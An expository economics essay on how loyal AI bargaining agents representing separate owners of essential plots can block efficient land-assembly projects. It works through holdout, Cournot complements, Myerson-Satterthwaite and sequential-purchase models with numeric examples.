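# Holdouts in Bargaining Between AI Agents: When Loyal Representation Blocks Projects Worth Doing

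## One project, many owners, and an agent for each

Some projects need the consent of many separate owners. A road needs every field on its route, and a large building may need every house on a street. Because each owner can refuse, any of them can demand far more than the property is worth to them, hoping the buyer will pay rather than lose the whole project. Economists and lawyers call such an owner a holdout. If one owner asks too much, or several ask a little too much, a project that would have left everyone better off does not happen. This problem now matters for AI because people have begun to use AI agents, software that acts for one person or firm, to buy and bargain for them.

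Suppose a developer wants to replace a street of ten houses with a block of flats. Each plot is an essential part, meaning that the project is worth nothing to the developer without it. Each household has an AI agent bargaining for it and is that agent's principal, the person or firm the agent represents. Each household also has a minimum price, the lowest payment at which it would be no worse off selling (economists call this the reservation price). This may be well above the market price, since it includes the trouble of moving and thirty years of attachment to the garden. In this example, the minimum price is $500,000 for every house, and the assembled site is worth $6 million to the developer.

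What a party gains from a deal, compared with no deal, is its surplus. If the developer pays $550,000 a house, each household has a surplus of $50,000 and the developer has one of $500,000. The total surplus is $1 million, and it would be $1 million at any other price, because the price only moves money between the parties. A project is efficient when it is worth more to its buyer than the owners' minimum prices added together:

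V > m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Here V is the buyer's value and each m is one owner's minimum price. On this street the buyer's value of $6 million exceeds the owners' combined minimum of $5 million, so the project is efficient.

Most clients would want their agent to practise faithful advocacy, which means bargaining solely to maximise the expected surplus of one's own principal, within the law. Suppose the agent for number 7 considers turning down $550,000 and demanding $750,000, and the developer will either pay or abandon the street. Success would raise the household's surplus from $50,000 to $250,000, so the demand is worth making for the household whenever the chance of success is better than one in five. At even odds, the household's expected surplus rises from $50,000 to $125,000, while the expected total surplus falls from $1 million to $500,000. The agent is following its instructions correctly,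 but they give no weight to other people's losses, and nearly everything it puts at risk belongs to other people. If all ten agents make the same demand, the total price is $7.5 million and the developer abandons the street.

### Coase and the price of bargaining

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives a well-known reason to expect better than this. It considers what happens when one business harms another and the two can bargain freely. In one example, a farmer grows a crop worth $12 at a cost of $10, for a net gain of $2. A neighbour's cattle stray onto the land and destroy $3 worth of the crop, and the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, so the farmer still nets $2. The cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 for the farmer to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. They therefore agree to stop the planting, which is the better use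 of resources because the $3 of damage exceeds the crop's $2 net gain. Coase then reverses the law so that the cattle-raiser owes nothing. The farmer will now offer money for a smaller herd, and the cattle-raiser forgoes that payment for every extra steer. The herd ends up the same size under either rule.

Hard bargaining does no harm in this account. Coase wrote that the payment in a similar deal, over a strip of land on the cattle's usual route, would depend on how shrewdly the two sides bargained, and that it would affect who got the money but not how anyone used the land. He concluded that if transactions cost nothing, people will always rearrange their rights when doing so raises the value of production. Later economists turned this into a theorem. In Medema's (2020) careful version, if agents are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources go to their efficient use regardless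 of how the law first distributed the rights.

Coase called it "a very unrealistic assumption" that making deals costs nothing. Somebody has to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. These costs are often high enough to prevent deals that would otherwise go through. They also give large landowners an advantage, because someone who owns a whole tract can rearrange its uses without bargaining, while our developer has to make ten separate deals.

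### The hope that AI agents will make bargaining cheap

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, argues in a 2025 essay written in a personal capacity, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, that if the costs of dealing are what prevent Coase's result, a technology that removes them should be very valuable. He imagines that everyone has a personal advocate, "a fiduciary extension of yourself", which learns its principal's circumstances and values and deals with millions of other agents. A delivery truck's agent, for example, would see a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would work out whether to pay the residents or drive round. Payments would settle disputes that now end in blunt bans or political fights. The state would still define property rights, enforce contracts and forbid what nobody should be able to buy.

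One of Krier's cases closely resembles our street. A developer wants to put an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood, and the developer's agent has to find out what sum would win each household's consent. If the residents ask for less than the developer is willing to pay, the building goes up and they receive compensation; otherwise it is not built. Krier takes this to reveal the most valuable use of the land. But efficiency depends on the least the residents would accept, so the test is reliable only if they ask for that minimum. On our street, a loyal agent had good reason to ask for more.

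Even the most hopeful account of AI bargaining, Krier's, does not rely on loyal agents alone. Krier asks what happens if a resident names "a really absurd price, holding everyone ransom", and answers that agents need further institutions on top of them, including a recurring fee on high claims and a club through which owners make a single joint offer.

Economists have put the same hope more cautiously. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, list the activities that make up transaction costs (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts, monitoring compliance) and observe that AI agents could do all of them at very low marginal cost. They expect AI agents to catch on first where people already hire human agents, including in real estate. Selling a house is also easy to delegate, because the agent mostly needs to know how the seller weighs price against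 speed. Standard models of bargaining assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. An AI agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start earlier, run many negotiations at once and keep each of them going for longer. But Shahidi and colleagues write that even if each person is right to adopt an agent, the overall outcome may still be worse than it could be.

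Krier expects competition between providers to be the main force pushing agents to become "powerful and loyal advocates", and Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers to want agents that are "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful". The market is therefore likely to demand agents that advocate faithfully for their customers.

So far people use personal agents mostly for shopping. Six weeks after its September 2026 launch, Meta's Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, a quarter of whom used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta is also working on a standard for consumers' agents to deal with those of businesses. OpenAI released its rival product, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

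How far cheap bargaining helps depends on what counts as a transaction cost. Krier lists "strategic holdouts" among the frictions that block private deals, next to imperfect information and legal costs. If holding out is a transaction cost by definition, Coase's result survives, but cheaper communication doesn't necessarily bring us closer to it. Software cuts the cost of finding owners and drafting contracts, but that doesn't by itself change the reason number 7 asked for $750,000. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes the same point about competing firms that automate more than is good for them jointly. It argues that even if negotiation were free, each firm would do better by staying out of the agreement, so the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. The paper adds that Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down among large numbers. In his discussion of factory smoke, however,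 large numbers are a problem because they make dealing expensive, and agents might remove that expense. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise the possibility that people free to choose their agents' preferences will race each other to the bottom and destroy surplus.

### Free riders, hold-up and sincere refusal

People often run the holdout together with other troublemakers, and the remedies differ.

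A free rider enjoys a shared good and leaves others to pay for it. *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (Miceli, 2009) formalises an earlier comparison from *Holdouts and Free Riders* (Cohen, 1991) using two small games. In the first, two neighbours each decide whether to buy something that also benefits the other. For example, it might cost $10, be worth $8 to the buyer and give the other neighbour $5. If both buy, each comes out $3 ahead. But anyone who buys alone loses $2, and once one has bought, the other does better to keep the $5 and pay nothing, so neither buys.

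The second game has two owners of adjacent plots. Suppose each plot is worth $500,000 to its owner and joining the plots adds $200,000, which Miceli assumes goes to the sellers. Each owner can sell now or wait. If both wait, the delay costs $40,000 in total.

| | The other sells now | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Owner sells now | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Owner waits | $700,000 | $580,000 |

Each owner does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and $40,000 is wasted. The project still goes ahead, but only because Miceli assumes that two owners who have both waited will then sell together. The game explains delay better than it explains failure. It is mainly useful for contrasting holding out with free riding. Free riding leads to too few purchases, which Miceli would remedy with a tax, while holding out leads to too few sales, which Miceli would remedy with a forced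 sale. A free rider's neighbours can also build the park without that person's money if they care enough, but nobody can build on number 7 without acquiring it.

Hold-up happens when one side has made an investment it cannot recover and the other side uses this to demand better terms. For example, a supplier builds machinery to fit one customer, who then insists on a lower price. The same thing can happen between AI agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes tasks in which one agent must take a loss early for a benefit that comes only later, which leaves it exposed to hold-up in between.

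Miceli and Segerson (2012) write in *Holdups and holdouts* that hold-up and holdout "are often confused". In the working-paper version, *Holdups and Holdouts*, they point out that in both cases an investor sinks money first and bargains over a necessary input afterwards. An investor who foresees that bargain may never invest, so some efficient projects are lost. A developer who has bought and demolished nine houses and now faces the tenth owner has both problems. But hold-up needs only one partner, and a firm contract signed before the money is spent will often prevent it. An owner on our street can hold out before the developer has spent anything, by declining to sign that contract.

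The owner hardest to tell apart from a holdout is the sincere refuser, who declines because the offer really is below their minimum price. Suppose the agent for number 7 says its client will not sell for less than $1.6 million. The client's minimum may actually be $500,000, like everyone else's, and the agent may have overestimated what the developer can afford. In that case the project is efficient, and forcing the sale would create $1 million of value. But the client may instead have been born in the house, intend to die there, and need the full $1.6 million to be no worse off. The minimum prices then add up to $6.1 million for a site worth $6 million, so the project should fail, and forcing the sale would destroy $100,000 of value.

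The developer, a court or a neighbour cannot tell a holdout from an owner whose minimum price really is as high as the agent claims, because the agent gives the same figure and the same reasons in both cases. Whatever a holdout demands, some sincere owner would demand too. Asking the agent does not help, because a loyal agent has no reason to admit to a low minimum, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information where this gets their principals a better price. The market price is not a substitute for the owner's true minimum either. Miceli notes that the law compensates owners at market value because nobody can observe their true minimum prices, that this generally pays them too little, and that it therefore risks too many forced sales.

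Later events sometimes show whether a demand was above the owner's minimum. If the owner of number 7 demands $1.6 million in March and sells for $700,000 in May, the March demand was above the minimum, unless the owner's circumstances changed in between. But if the developer gives up in April, nobody finds out, so blocked projects, which matter most here, leave the least evidence of why they failed.

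### What loyalty adds up to

AI agents can also miss good deals because they are badly designed. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), on the licensing of creative work, gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two. Better rules would fix this. This section is about cases where every agent is competent and does exactly what its principal wants.

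Several principals each own an essential part of a project, and each has an agent that practises faithful advocacy. The project is worth more to its buyer than the sum of the principals' minimum prices. Does the purchase go through? If it fails or is delayed, how much of the total surplus is lost?

If there is only one owner and everybody knows that owner's minimum price, Coase's reasoning looks sound, and the agents will argue only over the split. The outcome may change with the number of owners, what each agent knows about the others' limits, and whether the developer can build around a plot that costs too much. It may also depend on whether the developer can use a contingent contract, a purchase that takes effect only if all the other needed purchases are agreed too, and on each agent's mandate, the instructions and limits its principal sets before bargaining starts. Human owners also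 hold out, with or without a broker, so the fair comparison for loyal AI agents is with the bargaining they would replace, not with a world in which everyone names an honest price.

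## Why separate owners of essential parts ask for too much

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot imagined that one firm sells all the copper, another sells all the zinc, and both metals are used only to make brass. If either firm raises its price, people buy less brass, and the other firm loses sales too. Neither firm has a reason to care about the other's loss, so both charge too much, and brass costs more than it would if a single monopolist sold both metals. A merger would therefore help customers as well as the firms, which Cournot wrote "is exactly the opposite of what happens with competing producers".

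The American engineer Charles Ellet reached the same conclusion about canals a year later. He calculated that splitting a line between two companies would raise the total toll by a third (Linnemer 2022, *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*).

### Nine owners and nine sensible prices

Cournot's argument carries over to a project with a single buyer. Suppose n owners each hold an essential part, and each has a minimum price of zero, so every sale is efficient. The owners know only that the buyer's value for the whole set is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. They name their prices simultaneously. The buyer takes the set if it is worth more than the total price, P, which happens with probability 1 − P.

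An owner who asks p therefore expects to receive p(1 − P). If the other owners ask for Y between them, the owner's task is to choose p to maximise

p(1 − p − Y)

A higher price brings in more money if the sale happens but makes the sale less likely. The two effects balance when 1 − 2p − Y = 0. Since P = p + Y, this is the same as p = 1 − P. Every owner faces that condition, so they all ask the same price, P equals np, and

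p = 1/(n + 1)

The total price is n/(n + 1), and the project goes ahead with probability 1/(n + 1).

| Owners | Each asks | Total price | Chance of a sale | Owners' joint expected profit | Buyer's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.056 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

The row for two owners matches Ellet's canal example, since their total price of 0.67 is a third more than the 0.50 a sole owner asks. Even a sole owner loses half of the sales at that price. Nine owners lose nine-tenths of the sales, and their joint profit is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a sole owner.

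Each of the nine agents asks for 0.10, a fifth of what a sole owner would ask, so none looks greedy. Each has also served its principal as well as it could, given what the others did, because when eight agents ask for 0.80 in total, 0.10 is the best price for the ninth to ask. At these prices, each principal expects to receive 0.01. If the nine had asked for 0.50 in total, each principal would have expected 0.028, almost three times as much.

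The owners don't keep to the lower total, because each could earn more by raising its own price. Suppose eight owners ask for their share of that total, which is 0.056 each. The ninth owner's best price is then 0.28, which raises that owner's expected income from 0.028 to 0.077. The other eight lose 0.099 between them, twice what the ninth gains. Cournot wrote of competing producers that the price best for all of them "can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement", and the same is true of these owners. A fairly mild agreement might be enough. Linnemer cites a proof by Rey and Tirole that voluntary caps on each seller's price solve Cournot's problem.

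*On Cournot's theory of oligopoly with perfect complements* (Amir and Gama, 2025) shows that the result holds beyond uniform buyer values, for any smooth, downward-sloping demand curve, provided the sellers have the same costs. Adding another essential part with its own seller raises the total price and lowers both joint profit and total welfare. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a sale is e^(−P), where P is the total price. If the parts cost nothing to supply, each seller's best price is then exactly 1, whatever the others ask. An agent that could see every other agent's price in advance would still ask for 1, so better information about the other sellers would not solve the problem.

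Outcomes can also be worse than those in the table. If two of the nine owners each ask for more than the buyer could possibly pay, no sale can happen, and neither owner can rescue it by cutting their own price, so neither has a reason to change it. *Selling Complementary Goods* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and Nisan, 2017) points out that sellers of complementary goods can always get stuck this way, and proves that there is also a stable set of prices at which something sells.

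### When the owners' minimum prices are private too

In the nine-owner example, everyone knew that the owners' minimum prices were zero. On a real street, each household's minimum is private, and so is the developer's value. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite asked how well any bargaining procedure could do when neither side knows the other's figure.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each knows their own value for the object and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a range in which every figure is possible. The two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making. Both care only about their expected gain, either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and no outsider contributes money. They proved that, under these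 conditions, no bargaining procedure can produce a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does and in no other case.

The proof covers every possible procedure by using the revelation principle. Take any bargaining game, with any number of rounds, in which both sides play their best strategies. Imagine a trusted machine to which each side privately reports its value, and which then plays those same strategies for them. If either side could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, so its strategy wasn't the best one. Every game therefore has an equivalent in which both sides tell the truth, and the proof only needs to consider those.

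Each side needs a reason to report honestly. One way to provide it is to pay the seller the buyer's reported value and charge the buyer the seller's reported minimum. Neither can then improve their own price by misreporting, so both tell the truth and every good deal goes through. But if the buyer's value is 0.7 and the seller's minimum is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.7. Someone else has to supply the 0.3 difference, which is the entire gain from the deal.

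Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that when the buyer's and seller's values are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, full efficiency requires an outside subsidy of at least 1/6. The total expected gain from all efficient trades is also 1/6.

Without the subsidy, some good deals have to fail. In the uniform example, the best voluntary procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the gap between the two values must average at least 1/2 across the trades that happen. If every efficient trade happened, the average would be only 1/3. Excluding the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average, which reaches 1/2 once every trade with a gap below 1/4 is excluded.

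A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson shows how asking for too much can block a worthwhile deal. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose each side's value can be anywhere from zero to $1 million. A seller whose minimum is $400,000 will ask for about $517,000, and a buyer whose value is $600,000 will offer about $483,000. The deal would have created $200,000 of surplus, but it fails because each acted in its own interest, the seller by asking for more than its minimum and the buyer by offering less than its value.

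With a single owner, about 44% of the efficient trades fail in the uniform example. These are the least valuable trades, so only about 16% of the total surplus is lost.

### Why adding owners makes it worse

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, which may be negative, and the values are independent. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that, under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows, whereas the Coase theorem implies that the efficient decision will always result. In one of their examples, the probability goes to zero even though everyone knows that a yes is efficient.

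Intuitively, an owner who is unlikely to decide whether a deal goes through risks little by overstating what their part is worth. In *Concordance among Holdouts*, Kominers and Weyl (2010) say the basic problem is that "no individual is likely to scuttle a deal", so each can demand all of the gains.

Suppose each household on a street has a minimum price of either $400,000 or $600,000, with equal probability and independently of its neighbours. Everybody knows that the site is worth $550,000 a house to the developer. On a street of ten houses, the project is efficient unless eight or more households have the high minimum, so it should go ahead about 95% of the time. On a street of a hundred houses, it should almost always go ahead.

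Suppose a household's true minimum is $400,000, its agent is considering a claim of $600,000, and the project goes ahead whenever the claims add up to less than the site's value. On the street of ten, the false claim stops the project only if exactly seven of the nine neighbours have also claimed the high figure, which has a 7% chance of happening. On the street of a hundred, the chance that one false claim stops the project is less than one in a million. Exaggerating then carries almost no risk of losing the sale, so the developer can keep this household honest only by paying it nearly $600,000 anyway. Households with the high minimum would refuse anything less than $600,000. The developer therefore needs almost $600,000 a house but has $550,000.

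The developer could respond by promising to go ahead only if unusually few households claim the high figure. That makes exaggeration risky again, but it also blocks many worthwhile projects. In this example, under the best rule that lets any household refuse and uses no outside money, the sale goes through about 49% of the time with ten houses and less than 2% of the time with a hundred.

The collapse happens because each high claim costs the developer twice. The developer pays the claimant $600,000 and must spend, on average, another $200,000 to stop households with a low minimum from making the same claim. A high-minimum house therefore effectively costs $800,000 and a low-minimum house $400,000, for an average of $600,000. The developer can afford the sale only when well under half of the households happen to have the high minimum, which is fairly common among ten houses and very rare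 among a hundred.

In ordinary markets, where sellers are rivals, having more of them usually makes trade more efficient because each has less influence over the price. Kominers and Weyl contrast this with sales in which every seller is essential. As the number of essential sellers grows, each has less influence over whether the sale happens, and trade disappears.

How quickly the chance of a deal disappears depends on the size of the funding shortfall. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, study a nearly equivalent problem, the funding of public goods such as a shared park. They show that the most a group of n people can be induced to contribute voluntarily grows only in proportion to the square root of n. If the cost of the park grows more slowly than that, a payment rule can come close to full efficiency in a large group. If the cost grows faster, the chance of building the park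 goes to zero as the group grows, under any voluntary rule that covers the cost.

On our street, the equivalent of the park's cost is the shortfall between the site's value and the amount needed to pay every household the highest minimum that any of them might have. In the example this shortfall is $50,000 a house, so it grows in proportion to the number of houses, and projects on long streets fail. If it were $50,000 for the whole street regardless of length, projects on long streets would do better than those on short ones. But a site for a hundred houses is usually worth about ten times as much as a site for ten, so in most land projects the shortfall probably grows with the number of houses, as it does in the example.

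*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) reaches a result similar to Mailath and Postlewaite's without assuming that the planner knows exactly how likely each value is. It considers a profit-seeking provider of a public good who plans for the worst cases first. With many people and a constant cost per head, the provider is likely to supply the good only when nearly everyone values it highly. This is because people with high values know their reports won't change the decision, so the provider can't get them to pay more than people with low values. The same caution leads to efficient outcomes when the provider auctions a single object.

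### How much depends on the assumptions

Much of the damage arises because buyers and owners keep secret what they would accept. If the nine owners in Cournot's model knew that the buyer's value was exactly 0.8, any nine prices adding up to 0.8 would be stable, because an owner who asked for more would lose the sale. The owners might still fail to agree on how to divide the 0.8. Similarly, a developer who knew each household's minimum could make each one a take-it-or-leave-it offer just above it. Kominers and Weyl explain that such offers don't help a developer who lacks this knowledge, because to be sure of getting every plot, the developer has to offer each household the highest minimum it could have.

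With a single owner, a rough idea of the other side's limits may be enough for an efficient deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's minimum is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, each equally likely. A fixed price of 2 produces a sale in the only case where one is worth making, when the seller's minimum is 1 and the buyer's value is 3. Full efficiency becomes impossible again if the values in between have even a small chance of occurring, though a fixed price would still produce most of the worthwhile sales.

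Neighbours' minimum prices also probably rise and fall together, whereas Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem assumes they are independent. Xi and Xie describe a mechanism by Kosenok and Severinov that uses such correlations to reach full efficiency, but it requires exact knowledge of how everybody's values are jointly distributed, which a developer is unlikely to have.

Substitutes make an even bigger difference, at least in theory. Amir and Gama's model assumes that no part has one. In *Substituting complements*, Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi (2009) find that two interchangeable versions of each part are enough to make separate sellers better than a monopolist, if the sellers compete by setting prices. If they compete by choosing how much to supply, no number of substitutes is enough.

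In the nine-owner example, suppose eight of the parts each have a second, identical supplier. Rivals undercut each other until those eight parts cost nothing, and the owner of the ninth asks for 0.50, just as a sole owner would. The chance of a sale rises from 0.10 back to 0.50. The change is even greater if the developer can build on any eight of the nine plots. Whoever asks the most is left out, so the owners undercut each other until the total price falls to zero.

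A substitute for the whole site also helps the developer. If an equally good site were available elsewhere for 0.3, nine owners whose prices already added up to 0.3 would have no reason to ask for more, since the developer would buy that one instead. A developer who can redraw the plans around one house, or build on another street, is in a much stronger position than Cournot's brass-maker.

Complementary parts can also make efficient trade easier. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) considers separately owned assets whose owners can buy from each other as well as sell. When the assets differ, efficient trade is possible only if they are complements, because completing the set is then worth enough to cover the cost of getting the owners to take part. This setting is closer to two neighbours deciding which of them should own both plots than to a developer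 trying to buy a whole street.

An outside subsidy would solve the problem, but on the street of a hundred houses it would have to be about $50,000 a house, or $5 million in total, which is as much as the whole surplus the project is expected to create. The money isn't wasted, since it goes to the households. But if it comes from taxes, the subsidy gets around the need for the owners' unanimous consent by taking money from other people without asking for their consent.

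The remaining assumption is that everyone must consent. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that an earlier scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet is efficient without outside money, but some participants may expect to end up worse off than with no trade. On our street, these could include the owners who refuse sincerely. Kominers and Weyl accept that no mechanism can be fully efficient and also fully protect each owner's property rights. Their proposed mechanism, Concordance, protects individual owners only approximately.

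### Why cheaper communication isn't enough

Good deals fail in all of these models even though negotiating is free. Myerson and Satterthwaite's conclusion about the uniform example holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be", so it still applies when two AI agents exchange a thousand offers a second. The trusted machine in their proof is a fair description of an ideal AI agent, since it plays the best available strategy for its principal's true limit without error, and giving both sides such a machine doesn't change the outcome.

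Quick reactions to the other side's prices may even make things worse. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with two sellers of complementary goods and two kinds of buyer. Suppose one buyer would pay 2 for the pair and 99 others would pay 1. If each seller asks for 0.5, all 100 buy and the sellers take in 100. But suppose both sellers start at zero and take turns choosing the best reply to each other's price. The first moves to 1, because all 100 buyers will still pay that for the pair. The second earns nothing at zero, so it also moves to 1 and sells only to the buyer who will pay 2. Both are then stuck with total takings of 2, and faster software would only bring them to this result sooner.

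The outcome also depends on who runs the channel through which the agents communicate. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a buyer and a seller who can trade only through a broker. In the uniform example, a profit-maximizing broker arranges a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. One pair in eight then trades, compared with more than one in four under the best voluntary procedure and one in two if every efficient deal went through.

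Easy communication could still help owners find each other and form the kind of association Cournot recommended. In the nine-owner example, this would raise the chance of a sale from 0.10 to 0.50. But the owners would have to bind themselves to the joint price, since each gains by breaking away from it. If their minimum prices are private, they would also have to agree on how to divide the money, and each would have the same reason as before to claim a high minimum. To solve this problem, an agent would have to prove its principal's minimum price instead of just stating it, but a household that would accept $400,000 has a strong reason not to let its agent prove that.

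## How the order of purchases and the form of contract cause delay

If a developer buys parcels one at a time and cannot return them, each purchase strengthens the bargaining position of the owners who haven't sold yet. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) shows that this alone can stop an efficient project, even if everyone knows what the land is worth to everyone else and negotiating costs nothing.

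### Three parcels, one at a time

Suppose a developer wants to buy a site made up of three parcels. The whole site is worth $120,000 to the developer, and each parcel is worth $20,000 to its owner, so the surplus is $60,000. The developer negotiates with the owners one at a time, in a fixed order, and pays each as soon as they agree. In each negotiation, the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally. A parcel is worth nothing to the developer without the other two, and we assume for now that the developer can't resell it.

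Each price depends on what the developer expects to pay later, so we find the prices by working backwards from the last purchase. When the developer reaches the third owner, the money paid to the first two is gone whether or not the third one sells. With a sale, the developer would gain a site worth 120 and the owner would give up a parcel worth 20. They split the gain of 100 equally, so the third owner's price is 70. That makes the second parcel worth only 50 to the developer, which is the 120 minus the 70 still to pay. Its owner gives up 20, so the gain is 30 and the price is 35. The first parcel is then worth only 15 to the developer, which is the 50 minus the 35. Its owner needs at least 20, so the developer never starts and the whole surplus of 60 is lost.

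The owner who turns the developer down is a sincere refuser, because 15 is below that owner's minimum price. The holdouts are the two owners the developer hasn't met yet. An observer would see only the sincere refusal.

If the developer can resell any parcel for 20, it loses less by failing to agree with the third owner, because it can get 40 back for the first two parcels. The third owner's price therefore falls to 50. The second owner still gets 35, and the first gets 27.5. The project goes ahead, but the developer keeps only 7.5.

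In Miceli and Segerson's general version, n owners each have a minimum price of m, and the developer can get r for a single parcel. The project goes ahead only if

V ≥ nm + (2ⁿ − 1 − n)(m − r)

The first term on the right is the usual test of efficiency. The second is the extra value the project needs because the developer's money is at risk during the purchases. In the three-parcel example without resale, the extra is 4 × 20 = 80, so the site would have to be worth 140. The multiplier more than doubles with each additional owner. On our street of ten houses, the multiplier is 1,013 and the surplus is $1 million, so the project fails if the developer would lose even $1,000 per house on resale. An owner's attachment to a garden could easily make the loss larger than that. The formula assumes equal splits and sales that nobody can undo, so it greatly overstates the danger for a developer who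 has some way of backing out.

Negotiations can break down completely with only two sellers. Göller and Hewer (2015) point out in *Breakdown in multilateral negotiations* that this possibility did not show up in earlier models because they set everyone's minimum at zero. In the three-parcel example, a first owner with a minimum of zero would have accepted a share of the developer's 15.

### Why every owner wants to sell last

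In the resale version, the third owner gets 50 for land identical to the land the first owner sold for 27.5. If the owners can choose when to negotiate, each has a reason to wait until the others have sold. *The Hold-Out Problem* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2000) centres on this choice. In its model, owners may delay the start of negotiations because dealing last is an advantage. *A model of seller holdout* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2004), a later version with two sellers, finds that this delay happens only if the objects are worth more together than apart. The greater the extra value from combining them, the more likely a holdout is and the greater the loss it causes.

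In *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings*, Miceli and Segerson (2006) calculate the prices for two owners who can each negotiate now or later. Suppose each parcel is worth 20 to its owner and 14 on the market, the two together are worth 100, and delay costs the developer 6. If both owners sell now, each gets 40, and if both wait, each gets 38. If only one sells now, that owner gets 32 and the other gets 50. Each owner gets more by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and waste 6, as in Miceli's game with two adjacent plots.

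A weak point in this model is that the early seller accepts 32, when refusing would have led to a later sale alongside the neighbour for 38. An owner free to refuse would do so, and the neighbour would then have no early sale to exploit. Waiting would bring the neighbour 38, less than the 40 available from a joint sale now. The model therefore explains holding out only if the early owner cannot refuse a deal that is worse than no deal.

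Cai (2000), in *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, studies a buyer who bargains with sellers one at a time and pays cash. If everyone is patient, long delays can arise, and they quickly lengthen as the number of parties rises. With many parties, agreement may never be reached. In Cai's *Inefficient Markov Perfect Equilibria in Multilateral Bargaining* (2003), the buyer can move back and forth between sellers and play them off against each other. Some stable outcomes still involve wasteful delay, and the longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of players. These results show that delay is possible, but other stable outcomes of the same game have less delay or none.

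When sellers differ in size or bargaining strength, those differences may determine the order of purchases. Xiao (2018), in *Bargaining orders in a multi-person bargaining game*, finds that if bargaining has a fixed end, the buyer purchases from the smallest seller first and the largest last.

### How patience sets the shares

The equal split in these examples depends on an assumption about how patient each side is. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) derives the split from how much value the players lose by waiting. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each values a slice less if it comes a round later. Let d₁ and d₂ be the fractions of a slice's value that players 1 and 2 keep after one round of delay, so a patient player has a fraction close to 1.

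The first player offers the smallest slice that the second would accept. That slice is worth exactly as much to the second player as refusing, waiting a round and making the next proposal. The second player's proposal would follow the same rule in reverse. Putting the two conditions together gives the first player a share of

(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

If both players keep 0.99 of the value each round, the first gets just over half. If the first player is a developer with an expensive loan who keeps only 0.9, while the owner still keeps 0.99, the developer's share falls to about 9%. Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed amount each round. If the first player loses less per round than the second, the first gets all of the value, however small the difference.

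Whether the three-parcel project happens can depend on how patient each side is. If the developer won nine-tenths of the gain in each negotiation, the prices would be 24.3, 27 and 30, and the developer would keep 38.7 even without resale. If the third owner won nine-tenths, that owner's price would be 110. The second parcel would then be worth 10 to the developer, which is less than its owner would accept, so the project would fail at that purchase.

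With two players, the first proposal already reflects what each side would lose by waiting, so they agree at once. In Cai's model with many sellers, long delays can occur when the players are patient. This matters for AI agents because a principal can partly choose how patient its agent is.

### Purchases the developer can cancel

The third owner's 70 depends on the developer having already paid the other two. A contingent contract removes this advantage by letting the developer cancel every earlier purchase without penalty if a later one falls through. If a negotiation fails, the developer then loses only the hoped-for profit, so the third owner's position is no better than the first's. Miceli and Segerson show that the developer and the three owners then share the surplus equally, with 15 each.

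| Terms of purchase | First owner's price | Second owner's price | Third owner's price | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final, no resale | No sale | No sale | No sale | 0 |
| Final, resale at 20 | 27.5 | 35 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Developer can cancel | 35 | 35 | 35 | 15 |

Options lead to the same result. An option gives the developer the right to buy a parcel at a fixed price within a set period, so the developer can collect options on all three parcels and then exercise all of them or none. Without options, the second and third owners end up with no sale, and both would willingly promise in advance to accept 35. But the developer can't rely on that promise, because once it has bought the other parcels, a faithful agent will ask for 70, which is then best for its principal. An option makes the promise credible by binding the owner to it.

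In practice, however, options expire, and owners may charge for them. An owner who waits until the other options have a week left regains much of the last seller's advantage. The developer also loses any fee it has paid if the project collapses.

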